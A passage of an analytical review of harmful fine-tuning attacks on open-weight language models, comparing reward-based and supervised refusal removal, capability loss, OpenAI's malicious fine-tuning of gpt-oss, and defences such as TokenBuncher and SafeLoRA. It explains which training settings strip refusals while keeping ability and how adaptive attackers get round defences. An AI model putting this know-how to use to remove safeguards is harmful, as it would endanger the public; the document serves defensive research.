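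The low and middle learning rates also differ by a factor of ten. A rate between them, or stopping training earlier, might have given Qwen a high success rate with a smaller loss of ability. Without those runs, we can't tell how much of the trade-off comes from supervised training and how much from these particular settings.

The comparison on Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results with LoRA. The model kept 87.8% accuracy on GSM8K after the reward-based attack, but fell to 49.6% and 35.0% after the two supervised runs.

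### Where accuracy falls and where it doesn't

Liu and colleagues measured ordinary ability with 500 questions from each of three tasks: GSM8K, judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, and sorting news stories by topic. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Model | Original | After supervised | After reward-based | Reward-based minus supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.3% | 66.1% | 80.9% | +14.8 |
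| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.0% | 67.4% | 75.3% | +7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.4% | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 82.8% | 82.7% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% | +0.4 |

The reward-based attack preserves 4.7 points more ability on average, but almost all of that difference comes from the two Llama models. On the other three, the gap is below one point, about the size of the sampling error. Llama-3.1 also lost almost six points after the reward-based attack, so that attack can also reduce ability.

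The two studies report conflicting results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Liu and colleagues ran supervised training at the other study's middle learning rate, the model's average accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. A drop in GSM8K from 89% to 33%, as in the other study, would have lowered that average by about 19 points. The learning rate therefore can't explain the drop by itself. The studies also used different numbers of examples, and one took its answers from a public safety dataset while the other generated them with an unrestricted model. Supervised harmful fine-tuning seems able to preserve ordinary ability when the dataset is small and the answers are well written, although nobody varied the two factors separately.

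The drop in accuracy may also overstate how much ability the model lost. For Llama-3, about three-quarters of the 14.8-point gap comes from GSM8K, where the score after supervised training fell from 81.3% to 51.6%. On MATH, whose problems are much harder, its score fell only from 29.4% to 28.4%. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 56 points on GSM8K at the middle rate but only nine on MATH. It still solved 61% of MATH's competition problems, so it had not forgotten grade-school arithmetic.

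More likely, training on conversational answers changed how the model responds to simple questions, perhaps by making it answer without writing out the steps. This is a guess, but if it is right, an attacker could fix the drop in accuracy more easily than if the model had lost the ability. The DeepSeek model's results are another reason to distrust small changes in these scores. Its accuracy at sorting news stories rose by more than eight points after either attack, though neither set of harmful training data could have taught it that task.

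Liu and colleagues found almost no difference in open-ended conversation, which GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 10. Averaged over the five models, the ratings were 7.66 for the originals, 7.66 after supervised training and 7.72 after the reward-based attack.

The reward-based attack can also damage a model. With Llama-3, a learning rate five times the one Liu and colleagues chose reduced accuracy to 54.9% after 100 passes. At ten times the chosen rate, the attack worked faster at first, with 97.5% success and 72.7% accuracy after 20 passes. By 100 passes, both figures had dropped to zero, evidently because the model had stopped producing usable answers. So reinforcement learning also has a trade-off between speed and damage, and the published results come from settings that the researchers chose partly because they preserved ability.

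Models that refuse firmly can lose more ability when attacked. When the attack on Qwen3 used only four answers per prompt, the rating for conversation fell from 7.89 to 6.33. With sixteen answers per prompt, the rating was higher, although the paper gives it as 7.81 in one place and 7.31 in another. With LoRA, the average accuracy of the five models fell from 82.0% to 76.1% after the reward-based attack and to 72.5% after supervised training.

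### Fifteen models and an average

Russinovich and colleagues tested the attacked models on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following instructions. They divided each attacked model's score by the original model's score, so 100% means no loss. Most models stayed within a few percent of the original. The single-prompt attack's average success rate was 83%, and its combined score for success and ability was 79%, which implies that the models kept roughly 95% of their original performance.

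The team tuned the learning rate and the divergence penalty for each model family to avoid losing ability. A competent attacker would do the same, but the 95% is therefore what careful tuning can achieve. An attacker who skipped the tuning might end up with a less capable model.

Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. The table shows the scores for gpt-oss-20b.

| Benchmark | Original | Full prompt set | Single prompt | Abliteration |
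|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 49% | 48% | 55% | 55% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 79% | 83% | 82% | 78% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 40% | 41% | 47% | 49% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69% | 67% | 59% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 55% | 57% | 53% | 48% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 59% | 61% | 60% | 58% |

After training on the single prompt, the model scored ten points lower on following precise instructions. It gained six points on general knowledge and seven on one test of common sense, so its average was slightly higher than the original model's. These gains more likely come from a change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions, since training on a request for disinformation can't have taught it history or chemistry. The drop in instruction following may be real, and it could matter to an attacker who needs a model that does exactly what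 it is told. Training on the full prompt set lowered that score by only two points.

This model kept about as much ability after abliteration as after either reward-based run. The study included no supervised attack, so it can't show whether one would have reduced ability more.

The quality of ordinary images hardly changed either in the image generator they attacked. They compared it with the original on 1,000 captions, measuring how realistic the images were and how well they matched the text.

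### Why reinforcement learning might do less damage

Liu and colleagues attribute their result to the source of the training text. Supervised training fits the model to answers written by others, possibly in an unfamiliar style. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it can become harmful by producing some of those answers more often, and less of the model has to change.

The reward-based attack changed the model's predictions less than supervised training did. On harmful prompts, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.03 after the reward-based attack and 0.18 after supervised training. On ordinary prompts, it was 0.02 and 0.13.

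The figure of 0.03 looks impossibly small for a model that has gone from refusing nearly everything to refusing almost nothing. We can work out the least divergence that such a change requires. If the original gives harmful answers with probability $p$ and the attacked model with probability $q$, the divergence between their distributions over whole answers is at least

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

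For Llama-3, with $p = 0.018$ and $q = 0.969$, this comes to about 3.8. Even for the DeepSeek model, which answered 29% of harmful requests before the attack, it is about 1.1. So the published figures must be averages per token. Over a 500-token answer, an average of 0.03 per token adds up to 15, which is more than enough to allow the change.

On this reading, the two results are consistent. Qi and colleagues found that refusal depends mostly on the opening of an answer, so an attack can change the opening sharply and leave the rest close to what the original model would have written after the same opening. The average over all the tokens would then be small. A model trained on another model's prose has to change its style in every sentence, which raises the average. The figures for ordinary prompts are more direct evidence about ability, and they support the same conclusion.

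Divergence doesn't measure lost ability, however. A model can change its style a good deal without losing ability, as several of the supervised models in the table above seem to have done. Low divergence is consistent with the model keeping its ability, but it doesn't prove that training on its own answers was the cause, because the two attacks in this experiment differed in other ways. Most importantly, the learning rate was ten times higher for supervised training, which would be expected to move the model further whatever text it trained on.

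Feng and colleagues' lower learning rate for supervised training matched their rate for the reward-based attack, which allows a cleaner comparison. At that rate, Qwen2.5-7B lost almost no ordinary skill under supervised training. The smaller Qwen model scored four points lower after supervised training than after the reward-based attack on both GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, and Ministral scored three points lower on MMLU-Pro. Most of the large losses therefore disappear when the learning rates match, and a modest difference remains on two of the three models. The origin of the training text could explain that difference, but so could the larger number of updates in supervised training.

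The success rates at the matched rate support the own-outputs explanation. On Qwen2.5-7B, supervised training at the low rate reached 30.0%, while the reward-based attack reached 78.6% with fewer updates. Reinforcement learning evidently needed to change the model less to produce the same harm, at least on a model with firm refusals. When a model is trained toward unfamiliar text, some of the change goes into matching its style.

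The penalty for diverging from the reference model, which is meant to stop the new model from drifting, is not the main reason the attacked models keep their skill. Liu and colleagues removed it, while Feng and colleagues and Russinovich and colleagues kept a small one, and all three teams found that the models kept most of their skill. When Liu and colleagues restored the penalty on Llama-3, accuracy was 80.1% in one version and 79.8% in the other, against 80.9% without it, and these differences are within the noise. The penalty may still help an attacker who trains at a higher learning rate or for longer, but nobody tested this.

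Variety in the answers seems an even weaker explanation. Liu and colleagues report that their attacked model gave more varied answers than the original on both harmful and ordinary prompts, and they suggest that this helps it generalise. But their training objective included a small bonus for variety, and Feng and colleagues saw variety fall steadily over 1,000 updates of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Removing the bonus from the attack on Llama-3 raised accuracy from 80.9% to 86.9%, the opposite of what we would expect if variety helped. This minor change in settings also shifted accuracy by more than the 2.7 points by which the attacked model had beaten the original.

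To separate the effect of the text's origin from that of the training method, one could train a fresh copy of the model to imitate answers written by a reward-trained copy. If only the origin matters, the new copy should keep its skill about as well as the reward-trained one.

### A quiz that safety-trained models refuse

Ordinary benchmarks can't show how well an attacked model carries out harmful tasks. Feng and colleagues measured this in two ways. In the simpler one, Llama-3.1-70B rated each answer from 0 to 10 on how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm. On StrongREJECT, Qwen2.5-7B's answers averaged 9.07 after the reward-based attack, and 7.67 and 7.76 after supervised training at the middle and high rates.

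The rating seems too high, however. The original Qwen model scored 4.20 on HarmBench, although the safety classifier judged only 7.8% of its answers harmful. The original Ministral scored 6.24, with 21.5% judged harmful. Feng and colleagues noticed a related problem in training: in extreme cases, a model learned to write answers that the reward classifier scored highly but that people would not consider dangerous.

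Their second measure is WMDP-evil, a benchmark built from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Many of the WMDP questions are neutral and could appear in a university exam. The researchers had another language model rewrite each question so that the person asking states a malicious purpose, then rewrite it again to make the malice more explicit. They kept only the questions that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. The four options and the facts needed to answer stayed the same.

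| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| Supervised, low rate | 42.0% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| Supervised, middle rate | 42.3% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Supervised, high rate | 36.2% | 11.8% | 25.2% |
| Reward-based | 50.0% | 65.3% | 50.1% |

At first glance, the reward-based attack more than quadrupled the hazardous knowledge of Qwen2.5-7B. But a model that picked options at random would score 25%, and all three original models scored well below that. They can't have known less than nothing, so they were almost certainly declining to answer. If refusals count as errors, the score is the product of two quantities:

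$$\text{score} = w \times a$$

where $w$ is the share of questions that the model answers and $a$ is its accuracy on those. Suppose the original Qwen2.5-7B knew exactly as much as the attacked version, so that $a = 65.3\%$ for both. It would score 15.0% if it answered 23% of the questions and refused the rest. The whole rise could therefore come from the loss of refusals, with no new knowledge at all.

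The attack probably increased the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge. It rewarded harmful answers to general requests, and its classifier had no answer key for biology or chemistry, so the training could not have taught the model facts it lacked. The comparison can't separate knowledge from willingness because it uses only the malicious wording. The useful control would be to give the original model the same questions in WMDP's neutral wording, which it has less reason to refuse. The paper's summary figure of 50.1% is also hard to interpret, because the paper uses it in one place for the reward-based attack's improvement over supervised training and in another for how much an undefended model gains.

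WMDP-evil is more informative about harmful competence, and on it the reward-based attack beat every supervised run on every model. The gap is widest on Ministral, whose supervised versions answered between 65% and 71% of StrongREJECT requests harmfully but scored close to chance on WMDP-evil. They probably kept most of their knowledge, since they lost only four to seven points on MMLU-Pro, which is also multiple choice. They may have still refused the WMDP-evil questions, or answered with general remarks instead of choosing an option.

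Qwen2.5-7B must have had a failure of the second kind at the high rate, where it scored 11.8%, lower than before the attack. Refusals can hardly explain the whole drop, since the same model gave harmful answers to 68% of StrongREJECT requests. Either failure would inconvenience an attacker, but neither shows that the model has lost the underlying knowledge.

With LoRA, the gap on Qwen2.5-7B almost closed. The reward-based attack scored 55.0% and the two supervised runs scored 50.9% and 49.3%, although the supervised models had lost much more ordinary skill. Even on this benchmark, the size of the advantage depends heavily on how the attacker trains the model.

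Reasoning models may lose harmful competence when an attack stops them from reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that after supervised training, their models often answered harmful requests with the written reasoning left empty. After the reward-based attack, the models still reasoned, but about how to carry out the request instead of whether to refuse it. Skipping the reasoning may make little difference on a short factual request, but it would presumably hurt performance on a task with many steps. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern from example answers and did not measure its effect on difficult harmful tasks. They also found it in the DeepSeek model, whose ordinary accuracy was the same after both attacks, so this kind of damage could go entirely undetected in benchmarks of ordinary skill.

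### OpenAI's attempt to add dangerous skill

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it deliberately tried to give gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release, new dangerous skills. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge, specialised data and a large computing budget, who was far better equipped than the attackers in the studies above.

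OpenAI first removed the refusals through reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its performance on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This agrees with the academic studies of much smaller models, although, as in those studies, OpenAI tuned the training to preserve ability.

In the second step, the team trained the model for skill. For biology, it trained the model to browse the web and to work on tasks related to creating biological threats, with data from human experts. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. OpenAI called the whole procedure malicious fine-tuning.

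The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its own rules require stronger safeguards. The fine-tuned gpt-oss may have slightly extended what open models could do in biology, but it did not extend it substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI was assessing its own product and had a commercial interest in releasing it, but it also published an unusually demanding test that most developers of open models have not reported. The harder problem is the standard of comparison, which is whether a model adds much to what other open models can already do. That threshold rises with each release, so a series of small additions could add up to a large one without any single developer having to object.

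The verdict is also limited to its time, because it compares one open model with o3 and the open models of mid-2025, and frontier systems have since moved well beyond both. "Worst case" meant the worst OpenAI could achieve at that time with its data and methods, and the weights will stay available while those improve. The tests give no assurance about newer open models, which would be more capable before the same training began.

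Adding skill took OpenAI specialised data, training environments and a great deal of computing. Removing refusals took far less, and Russinovich and colleagues did it to the smaller gpt-oss model with a single prompt. An attacker who removes the refusals from a more capable model can use the skill it already has. As open models become more capable, attackers have less need to add skill, and it matters more that removing refusals leaves ability intact.

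## Which defences hold, and whether the damage can be undone

A developer can try to release a model that resists further training, or to repair one after an attack. Trim-K and similar filters don't help here, because the attacker runs the training and chooses the data. Most published defences are designed to stop supervised harmful fine-tuning. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that a provider can run on a customer's reward function, and describes defences against harmful reinforcement learning as "still underexplored".

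### Rehearsing a supervised attack

Many defences include a simulated attack in safety training, so that the model learns to withstand a real one. In a survey of fifteen defences, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, write this approach as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h)$$

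Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ keeps the model safe and useful, $D_h$ is a set of harmful requests with harmful answers, $\theta'$ is the weights after the simulated attack, and $R$ penalises whatever the defender doesn't want in those weights. In the defence Booster, the simulated attack is one step of harmful fine-tuning, and $R$ measures how much that step improves the model's fit to the harmful answers. *TamperBench* (2026) describes another defence, TAR, which simulates several steps and trains the model to stay safe after them. T-Vaccine disturbs the model's activations in safety-relevant layers while training it to refuse, without simulating a training run.

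A rehearsal of this kind works only if the real attack resembles it. In a supervised attack, every update pushes the model toward a fixed set of written answers, so a defender can guess the direction of those updates by training on similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the direction depends on which answers the model writes and how the judge scores them, so it changes as the model changes. The attack may reinforce a harmful answer unlike any in the defender's set. But both attacks must make the opening words of a refusal less likely, so a supervised rehearsal may still give some protection.

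Defences that rehearse harmful fine-tuning have also proved weak against it. Zloczower and colleagues, who had not invented any of the defences, applied six of them to four open models. They then ran ordinary supervised harmful fine-tuning for three passes over 9,000 examples, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In every run the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1, at the highest learning rate, the defended models' final harm scores were within 0.013 of the undefended model's. One defence kept harm low throughout on one model, and in several runs the harm came back only as the model lost ability. The attacker can decide how long to train after the developer has settled on a defence and released the weights.

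### T-Vaccine and SafeLoRA

Liu and colleagues tested two defences on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against both their supervised and their reward-based attack. One of them, T-Vaccine, made the model slightly safer before any attack, lowering the attack success rate from 1.79% to 0.50%. After an attack with 64 prompts, it lowered the success rate by 14.68 points for the supervised attack but only 6.70 points for the reward-based one. If the undefended rates were the 84.28% and 96.86% from their main experiment, the attacks still succeeded about 70% and 90% of the time.

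Liu and colleagues also used a mixture of 100 harmful and 900 harmless examples from T-Vaccine's own evaluation. The supervised attack's success rate fell by 5.98 points, and the reward-based attack's rose by 0.80. They conclude that mixing in safe data made the reward-based attack stronger. But with 820 test requests, a rise this small could easily be chance, so the result shows only that T-Vaccine did not help against that attack.

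After fine-tuning, SafeLoRA projects the weight changes from training onto a subspace associated with safety. Liu and colleagues tried one version that selects 100 weight matrices to correct and another that selects them by a similarity threshold. The harm score is the average rating of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Attack | Measure | No defence | 100 matrices | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
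| Supervised | Harm score | 4.81 | 4.49 | 3.12 |
| | Ordinary accuracy | 66.1% | 65.7% | 72.5% |
| Reward-based | Harm score | 4.96 | 4.68 | 3.33 |
| | Ordinary accuracy | 80.9% | 79.3% | 79.6% |

The threshold version helped against both attacks and reduced accuracy only slightly. Measured against the original Llama-3's harm score of 1.15, it removed about 46% of the harm added by the supervised attack and 43% of the harm added by the reward-based attack. The harm score fell by almost the same amount in both cases (1.63 and 1.69), although Liu and colleagues write that SafeLoRA is substantially less effective against their attack. SafeLoRA may have worked about equally well against both because it edits the change in the weights, whatever training produced it.

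A score of 3.33 is still far from safe. Somebody must also apply SafeLoRA after training, which an attacker with the weights would not do. It could help a hosting provider, or a customer who damaged a model by accident. Liu and colleagues did not invent either defence, so these are outside tests, but they cover one model and use an attack that the testers designed.

### The bound behind TokenBuncher

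Feng and colleagues designed TokenBuncher specifically to defend against reward-based attacks. It relies on the fact that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. If the model has only one answer to a harmful request, every sample gets the same score, so GRPO can't teach it a different answer, whichever judge does the scoring.

Their theorem makes this precise. For one request, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$, and let $A(y)$ be its score after any divergence penalty, never larger in size than $A_{\max}$. A model converts raw numbers, called logits, into probabilities, and the learning signal that reaches the logits is

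$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(y)\,(e_y - \pi)\big]$$

where $e_y$ is a list with a 1 for the answer that the model gave and a 0 for every other answer. The bracket $e_y - \pi$ compares the answer with what the model was likely to say. If one answer has probability 1, the bracket is always zero, and the signal is zero for any score. Otherwise the size of the signal is at most

$$A_{\max}\sqrt{1 - \textstyle\sum_y \pi(y)^2} \;\le\; A_{\max}\sqrt{H(\pi)}, \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y)$$

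where $H$ is the entropy of the model's answers. The weights affect the logits only to a limited degree, so the signal that reaches the weights obeys the same kind of limit:

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert \le C\sqrt{\bar{H}}$$

Here $J$ is the attacker's objective, $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy over the attacker's requests, and $C$ is a constant that grows with the largest possible reward.

This limit falls slowly as the entropy decreases because it depends on the entropy's square root. Suppose the model gives the same refusal 99% of the time and one other answer 1% of the time. The entropy is then 0.056 and its square root is 0.24. If the other answer becomes a hundred times rarer, the square root falls to 0.032, only about seven times smaller. The entropy therefore has to be very low before the theorem gives a strong guarantee.

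The theorem also assumes that the attacked model stays close to the reference model, which Feng and colleagues say holds early in training, so it cannot rule out an attack that slowly escapes the defence. Entropy also adds up along an answer, so a 200-token answer with an average entropy of 0.01 per token has a total entropy of 2, even if each token is almost certain.

### Why lowering entropy was not enough

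The obvious way to use the theorem is to train the model to have low entropy on harmful requests. Feng and colleagues tested this as a baseline against a GRPO attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 78.59% to 42.49% on StrongREJECT and from 45.00% to 40.50% on HarmBench. Results were similar on the smaller Qwen model.

The attack worked despite the defence for two reasons. First, low entropy on the defender's requests did not carry over to all of the attacker's. During the first ten steps of the attack, most answers got the same low reward, but a noticeable share got a high one, and the attack built on those. Second, the defence left the model's ability almost intact. After the attack, accuracy on WMDP-evil, the quiz with malicious wording, was 56.44% with the defence and 65.34% without it.

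The second problem is that low entropy pushes the probability of every token except the preferred one toward zero but leaves those tokens in the same order. Once an attack lowers the probability of the refusal, the harmful tokens that ranked just below it become the most likely again.

TokenBuncher addresses both problems. The defender also uses reinforcement learning, to reduce entropy across a wider range of answers. The model writes several answers to each of 10,000 harmful requests, and the reward is the negative of their average entropy, so the most predictable answers score highest. Because the model samples its own answers, training also reaches unusual ones that the simple method missed. On 800 ordinary requests, the reward penalises divergence from the original model, so that the answers to those requests stay varied.

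To make a successful attack useless, the defender adds what Feng and colleagues call the Token Noiser. At each position in an answer to a harmful request, the model trains toward the target

$$q(y) = \begin{cases} 1-\lambda & \text{if } y = y^* \\ \lambda\,\tilde{z}_y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $y^*$ is the token in the safe answer and the $\tilde{z}_y$ are random numbers that add up to 1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the safe token gets 99% of the probability and random noise spreads the remaining 1% over the rest of the vocabulary. This scrambles the order of the unlikely tokens. If an attacker later moves probability away from the safe token, much of it goes to random words, and the answers turn into nonsense.

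The noise adds entropy, which works against the first part of the training. In a model with 150,000 possible tokens, matching the target exactly would give each token an entropy of about 0.17. Feng and colleagues therefore only reduce entropy for the first eighth of the training, and then alternate between the two aims.

### What TokenBuncher achieved

In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, each with four reinforcement learning algorithms: GRPO, PPO and two related algorithms. They compared TokenBuncher with four defences built for supervised attacks. Of these, RepNoise scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful content, while CTRAP and SEAM aim to make the model lose its general ability when someone trains it on harmful data. The attack success rates below average the published results across all the attacks and across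 HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Ordinary accuracy is averaged over two mathematics tests and MMLU-Pro, measured before any attack.

| Defence | Attack success rate after the attack | Ordinary accuracy before it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 64.0% |
| RepNoise | 61.7% | 52.3% |
| SEAM | 56.6% | 40.2% |
| CTRAP | 55.4% | 42.2% |
| Booster | 52.8% | 45.4% |
| TokenBuncher | 0.6% | 63.8% |

The paper's headline figure is a 52.4% cut in the average harmful score, its name for this success rate, and its text gives the protected models an average of 0.28%. Neither number matches the detailed results, which show a fall from 62.9% to 0.6%. The headline figure therefore understates the defence and the 0.28% slightly overstates it, but the effect is very large whichever figures are used.

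The comparison with the other defences is less certain. Feng and colleagues ran all four with default settings, and each lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 to 24 points before any attack. Losses that large suggest the defaults did not suit these models, so tuned versions might have done better. Still, their measurements during training show that the other defences had stopped protecting the models by about step 50.

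The defence also held on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, where the success rate after a GRPO attack was at most 0.32%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with little safety training, answered 24.75% of HarmBench requests and 37.38% of StrongREJECT requests harmfully before any attack. TokenBuncher lowered both rates to about 12%, and they stayed there after an attack. Reducing entropy makes the model's usual answer more fixed, whether that answer is safe or harmful, so the method probably protects only the safety the model already has.

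The protection had little effect on ordinary use. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average, and scores on a test of creative thinking hardly changed, although low entropy might have been expected to lower them. The clearest drop was in compliance with harmless requests that look dangerous, which fell by 2.4 to 3.2 points across the three models. Honest customers could apparently still fine-tune a protected model. Supervised training on a number puzzle and reinforcement learning on school mathematics improved the protected version of the smaller Qwen model about as much as the original. After either kind of training, or after DPO, a harmful attack still succeeded less than 1% of the time.

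Without the noise, the attack on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded only 1.25% of the time on HarmBench and 2.24% on StrongREJECT, so reducing entropy had stopped most of the harm by itself. But accuracy on WMDP-evil rose from about 15% to 46.67% after the attack, which means the model had become willing to answer many of those questions. With the noise, accuracy was 7.96%. The noise also made the attacked model worse at ordinary tasks. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 68.8% with the noise and 89.0% without it.

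### Attackers who know about the defence

Feng and colleagues also simulated attackers who adapt to TokenBuncher, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the training settings or training for up to five times as long raised the success rate to at most 3.12%. An attack aimed at the entropy mechanism reached 1.60% on StrongREJECT with the noise and 71.88% without it, so the noise is essential against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

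The defence did worst against harmful requests that differed most from the defender's training data. The attack succeeded 13.50% of the time on HarmBench and 14.06% on StrongREJECT. After the defender added a sample of such requests to the training data, the rates fell to 0.50% and 0%. But this fix relied on the defender having seen the attacker's kind of data in advance, and an open model's developer would have to anticipate that data before release. In another adaptive test, with an attack in several stages, harmful answers returned as the model lost ability, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker who accepts this loss can still get harmful-sounding output.

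These tests are broader than most, but the defence's designers also designed them. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks against machine learning, which advises that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The longest attack on TokenBuncher by reinforcement learning alone ran for 500 steps. The TokenBuncher paper passed peer review for the CCS conference, but no outside team appears to have reproduced its results. The six older defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested had also done well in their inventors' own tests.

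### Reward Neutralization

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, May 2025) describes a simpler defence that also tries to leave an attacker's judge nothing to reward. The method, Reward Neutralization, uses GRPO to teach the model to refuse harmful requests as briefly as possible. The reward is highest for a short refusal with no information in it, and lower for explanations or technical details, even if the answer ends in a refusal. A one-line refusal contains almost nothing the judge could prefer, unlike a long refusal that discusses the subject.

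Cao trained Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B on 60 to 80 prompts in each of two areas, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. Cao then tested them with a 200-step GRPO attack, with 20 new prompts per area. A reward model for each area scored the answers from 0 (a refusal) to 10 (a detailed harmful answer).

| Model | Standard, step 50 | Standard, step 200 | Defended, step 50 | Defended, step 200 |
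|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.9 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 8.4 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The defended models stayed at 2.0 or below, but Qwen's figure was still rising when the test stopped, from 0.1 at step 50 to 1.5 at step 100 and 2.0 at step 200. Cao argues that the attacker's expected reward stays low and nearly constant, but GRPO standardises scores within each group, so low scores stop the learning only if they are also equal. A longer attack would show whether the effects of small differences between refusals keep accumulating.

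The measurement is also weak. The same scores were used in the attack's reward and to measure harm, so the test cannot separate real harm from answers that merely score well with the reward model. The paper prints one answer each from a standard and a defended model after 185 steps. The standard model gave repetitive near-nonsense about unstable chemicals, and the defended model gave a six-word fragment that was neither an answer nor a refusal. Both models had apparently lost some ability to write, which might partly explain a low harm score. Cao reports no test of ordinary skill, so it is unclear whether the defence itself did damage. Cao also reports no test against an attacker who knows about the defence.

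Each area also needs its own training, and Cao claims protection only within the areas trained. The one-prompt attack by Russinovich and colleagues weakened refusals far beyond its own topic, so protecting two areas may not protect the whole model. All the evidence for this defence comes from one independent researcher, and nobody else appears to have reproduced it.

### Reversing the reward

The natural way to repair a model after a successful attack is to run the same training with the scores reversed. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 64 prompts from their attack, giving refusals the highest reward and full compliance the lowest. They applied it to a DeepSeek model that had no dedicated safety training and to the Llama-3 model they had already attacked.

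| Model | Stage | Attack success rate | Harm score (1–5) | Conversation rating (1–10) | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Before | 29.05% | 2.98 | 7.22 | 74.33% |
| | After | 0.36% | 1.13 | 6.39 | 73.73% |
| Llama-3-8B, attacked | Before | 96.86% | 4.96 | 7.73 | 80.93% |
| | After | 96.48% | 4.67 | 2.73 | 52.90% |

The DeepSeek model became safe but lost a modest amount of conversational ability. The attacked Llama-3 stayed harmful and lost much of its usefulness. Liu and colleagues infer a fundamental asymmetry, in which 64 prompts are enough to destroy safety training but not to restore it.

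Two of the figures for the attacked Llama-3 cannot both be right. The success rate counts answers that score 5, so a rate of 96.48% requires an average score of at least 4.86, even if every other answer scores 1. The paper gives an average of 4.67, which would allow a success rate of at most about 92%. The repair clearly failed on either figure, but its exact effect is uncertain.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the repair worked on a DeepSeek model that had never been attacked and failed on a Llama-3 that had. The DeepSeek model gave fully harmful answers to only 29% of requests at the start, so the reward already had many safer answers to strengthen. With yes-or-no scores and groups of four answers, about 74% of its groups would have contained unequal scores, against about 12% for the attacked Llama-3. But lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. The original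 Llama-3 answered 1.8% of requests harmfully, which gives unequal scores in only about 7% of groups, and the attack still worked.

The collapse in usefulness may come from the training setup. Too high a learning rate ruined Llama-3 in the attack experiments, so the repair may have needed its own settings. The repair also used only harmful prompts and gave no reward for answering ordinary requests well. The same omission made Llama models less helpful in *Jev-as-a-Reward*.

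The same paper's SafeLoRA results are evidence against a general asymmetry. The threshold version lowered the harm score of the same attacked Llama-3 to 3.33 and kept its conversation rating at 7.40. SafeLoRA undid nearly half of the attack, so the experiment supports only the narrower claim that simply reversing the reward did not repair this model. To test the asymmetry, researchers would have to attack several models and then repair each one with properly tuned training, including supervised examples of refusals and ordinary answers.

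Someone who still has the original weights and doesn't mind losing the fine-tuning can go back to those weights. Repair matters to a customer who fine-tuned a model for a legitimate purpose, accidentally damaged its safety and wants to keep what it learned. Liu and colleagues tested their repair on a model they had deliberately damaged with 64 harmful prompts, without training it on a legitimate task, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the repair would work for that customer.

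## What reinforcement fine-tuning services add to the risk

The developer of an open model has to build in a defence such as TokenBuncher before release. On a hosted service, the provider can monitor a training job, stop it or refuse to release the result. But the service also lets customers train models whose weights they cannot obtain. The added risk depends on what the customer controls and what the provider checks.

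### One job, from prompts to model

OpenAI has documented its service in the most detail, and Microsoft's works much the same way. The customer starts by uploading prompts. OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 and suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred. Each prompt can carry extra information for the grader, such as a reference answer. Microsoft requires every example to end with the user's message, so the file holds no finished answer for the model to imitate. OpenAI automatically screens both the training prompts and the test prompts.

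The customer also supplies the grader. The simplest kind checks whether an answer matches a reference and returns 0 or 1. Another measures how similar two texts are. A customer can also write a scoring program in Python or instructions for a second model that scores each answer, and can combine several graders with a formula. In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of the score comes from an exact match on the verdict, and half from GPT-4o's rating of the explanation. The grader is part of the job, so the provider has the scoring rule, including any instructions for the second model, before training starts.

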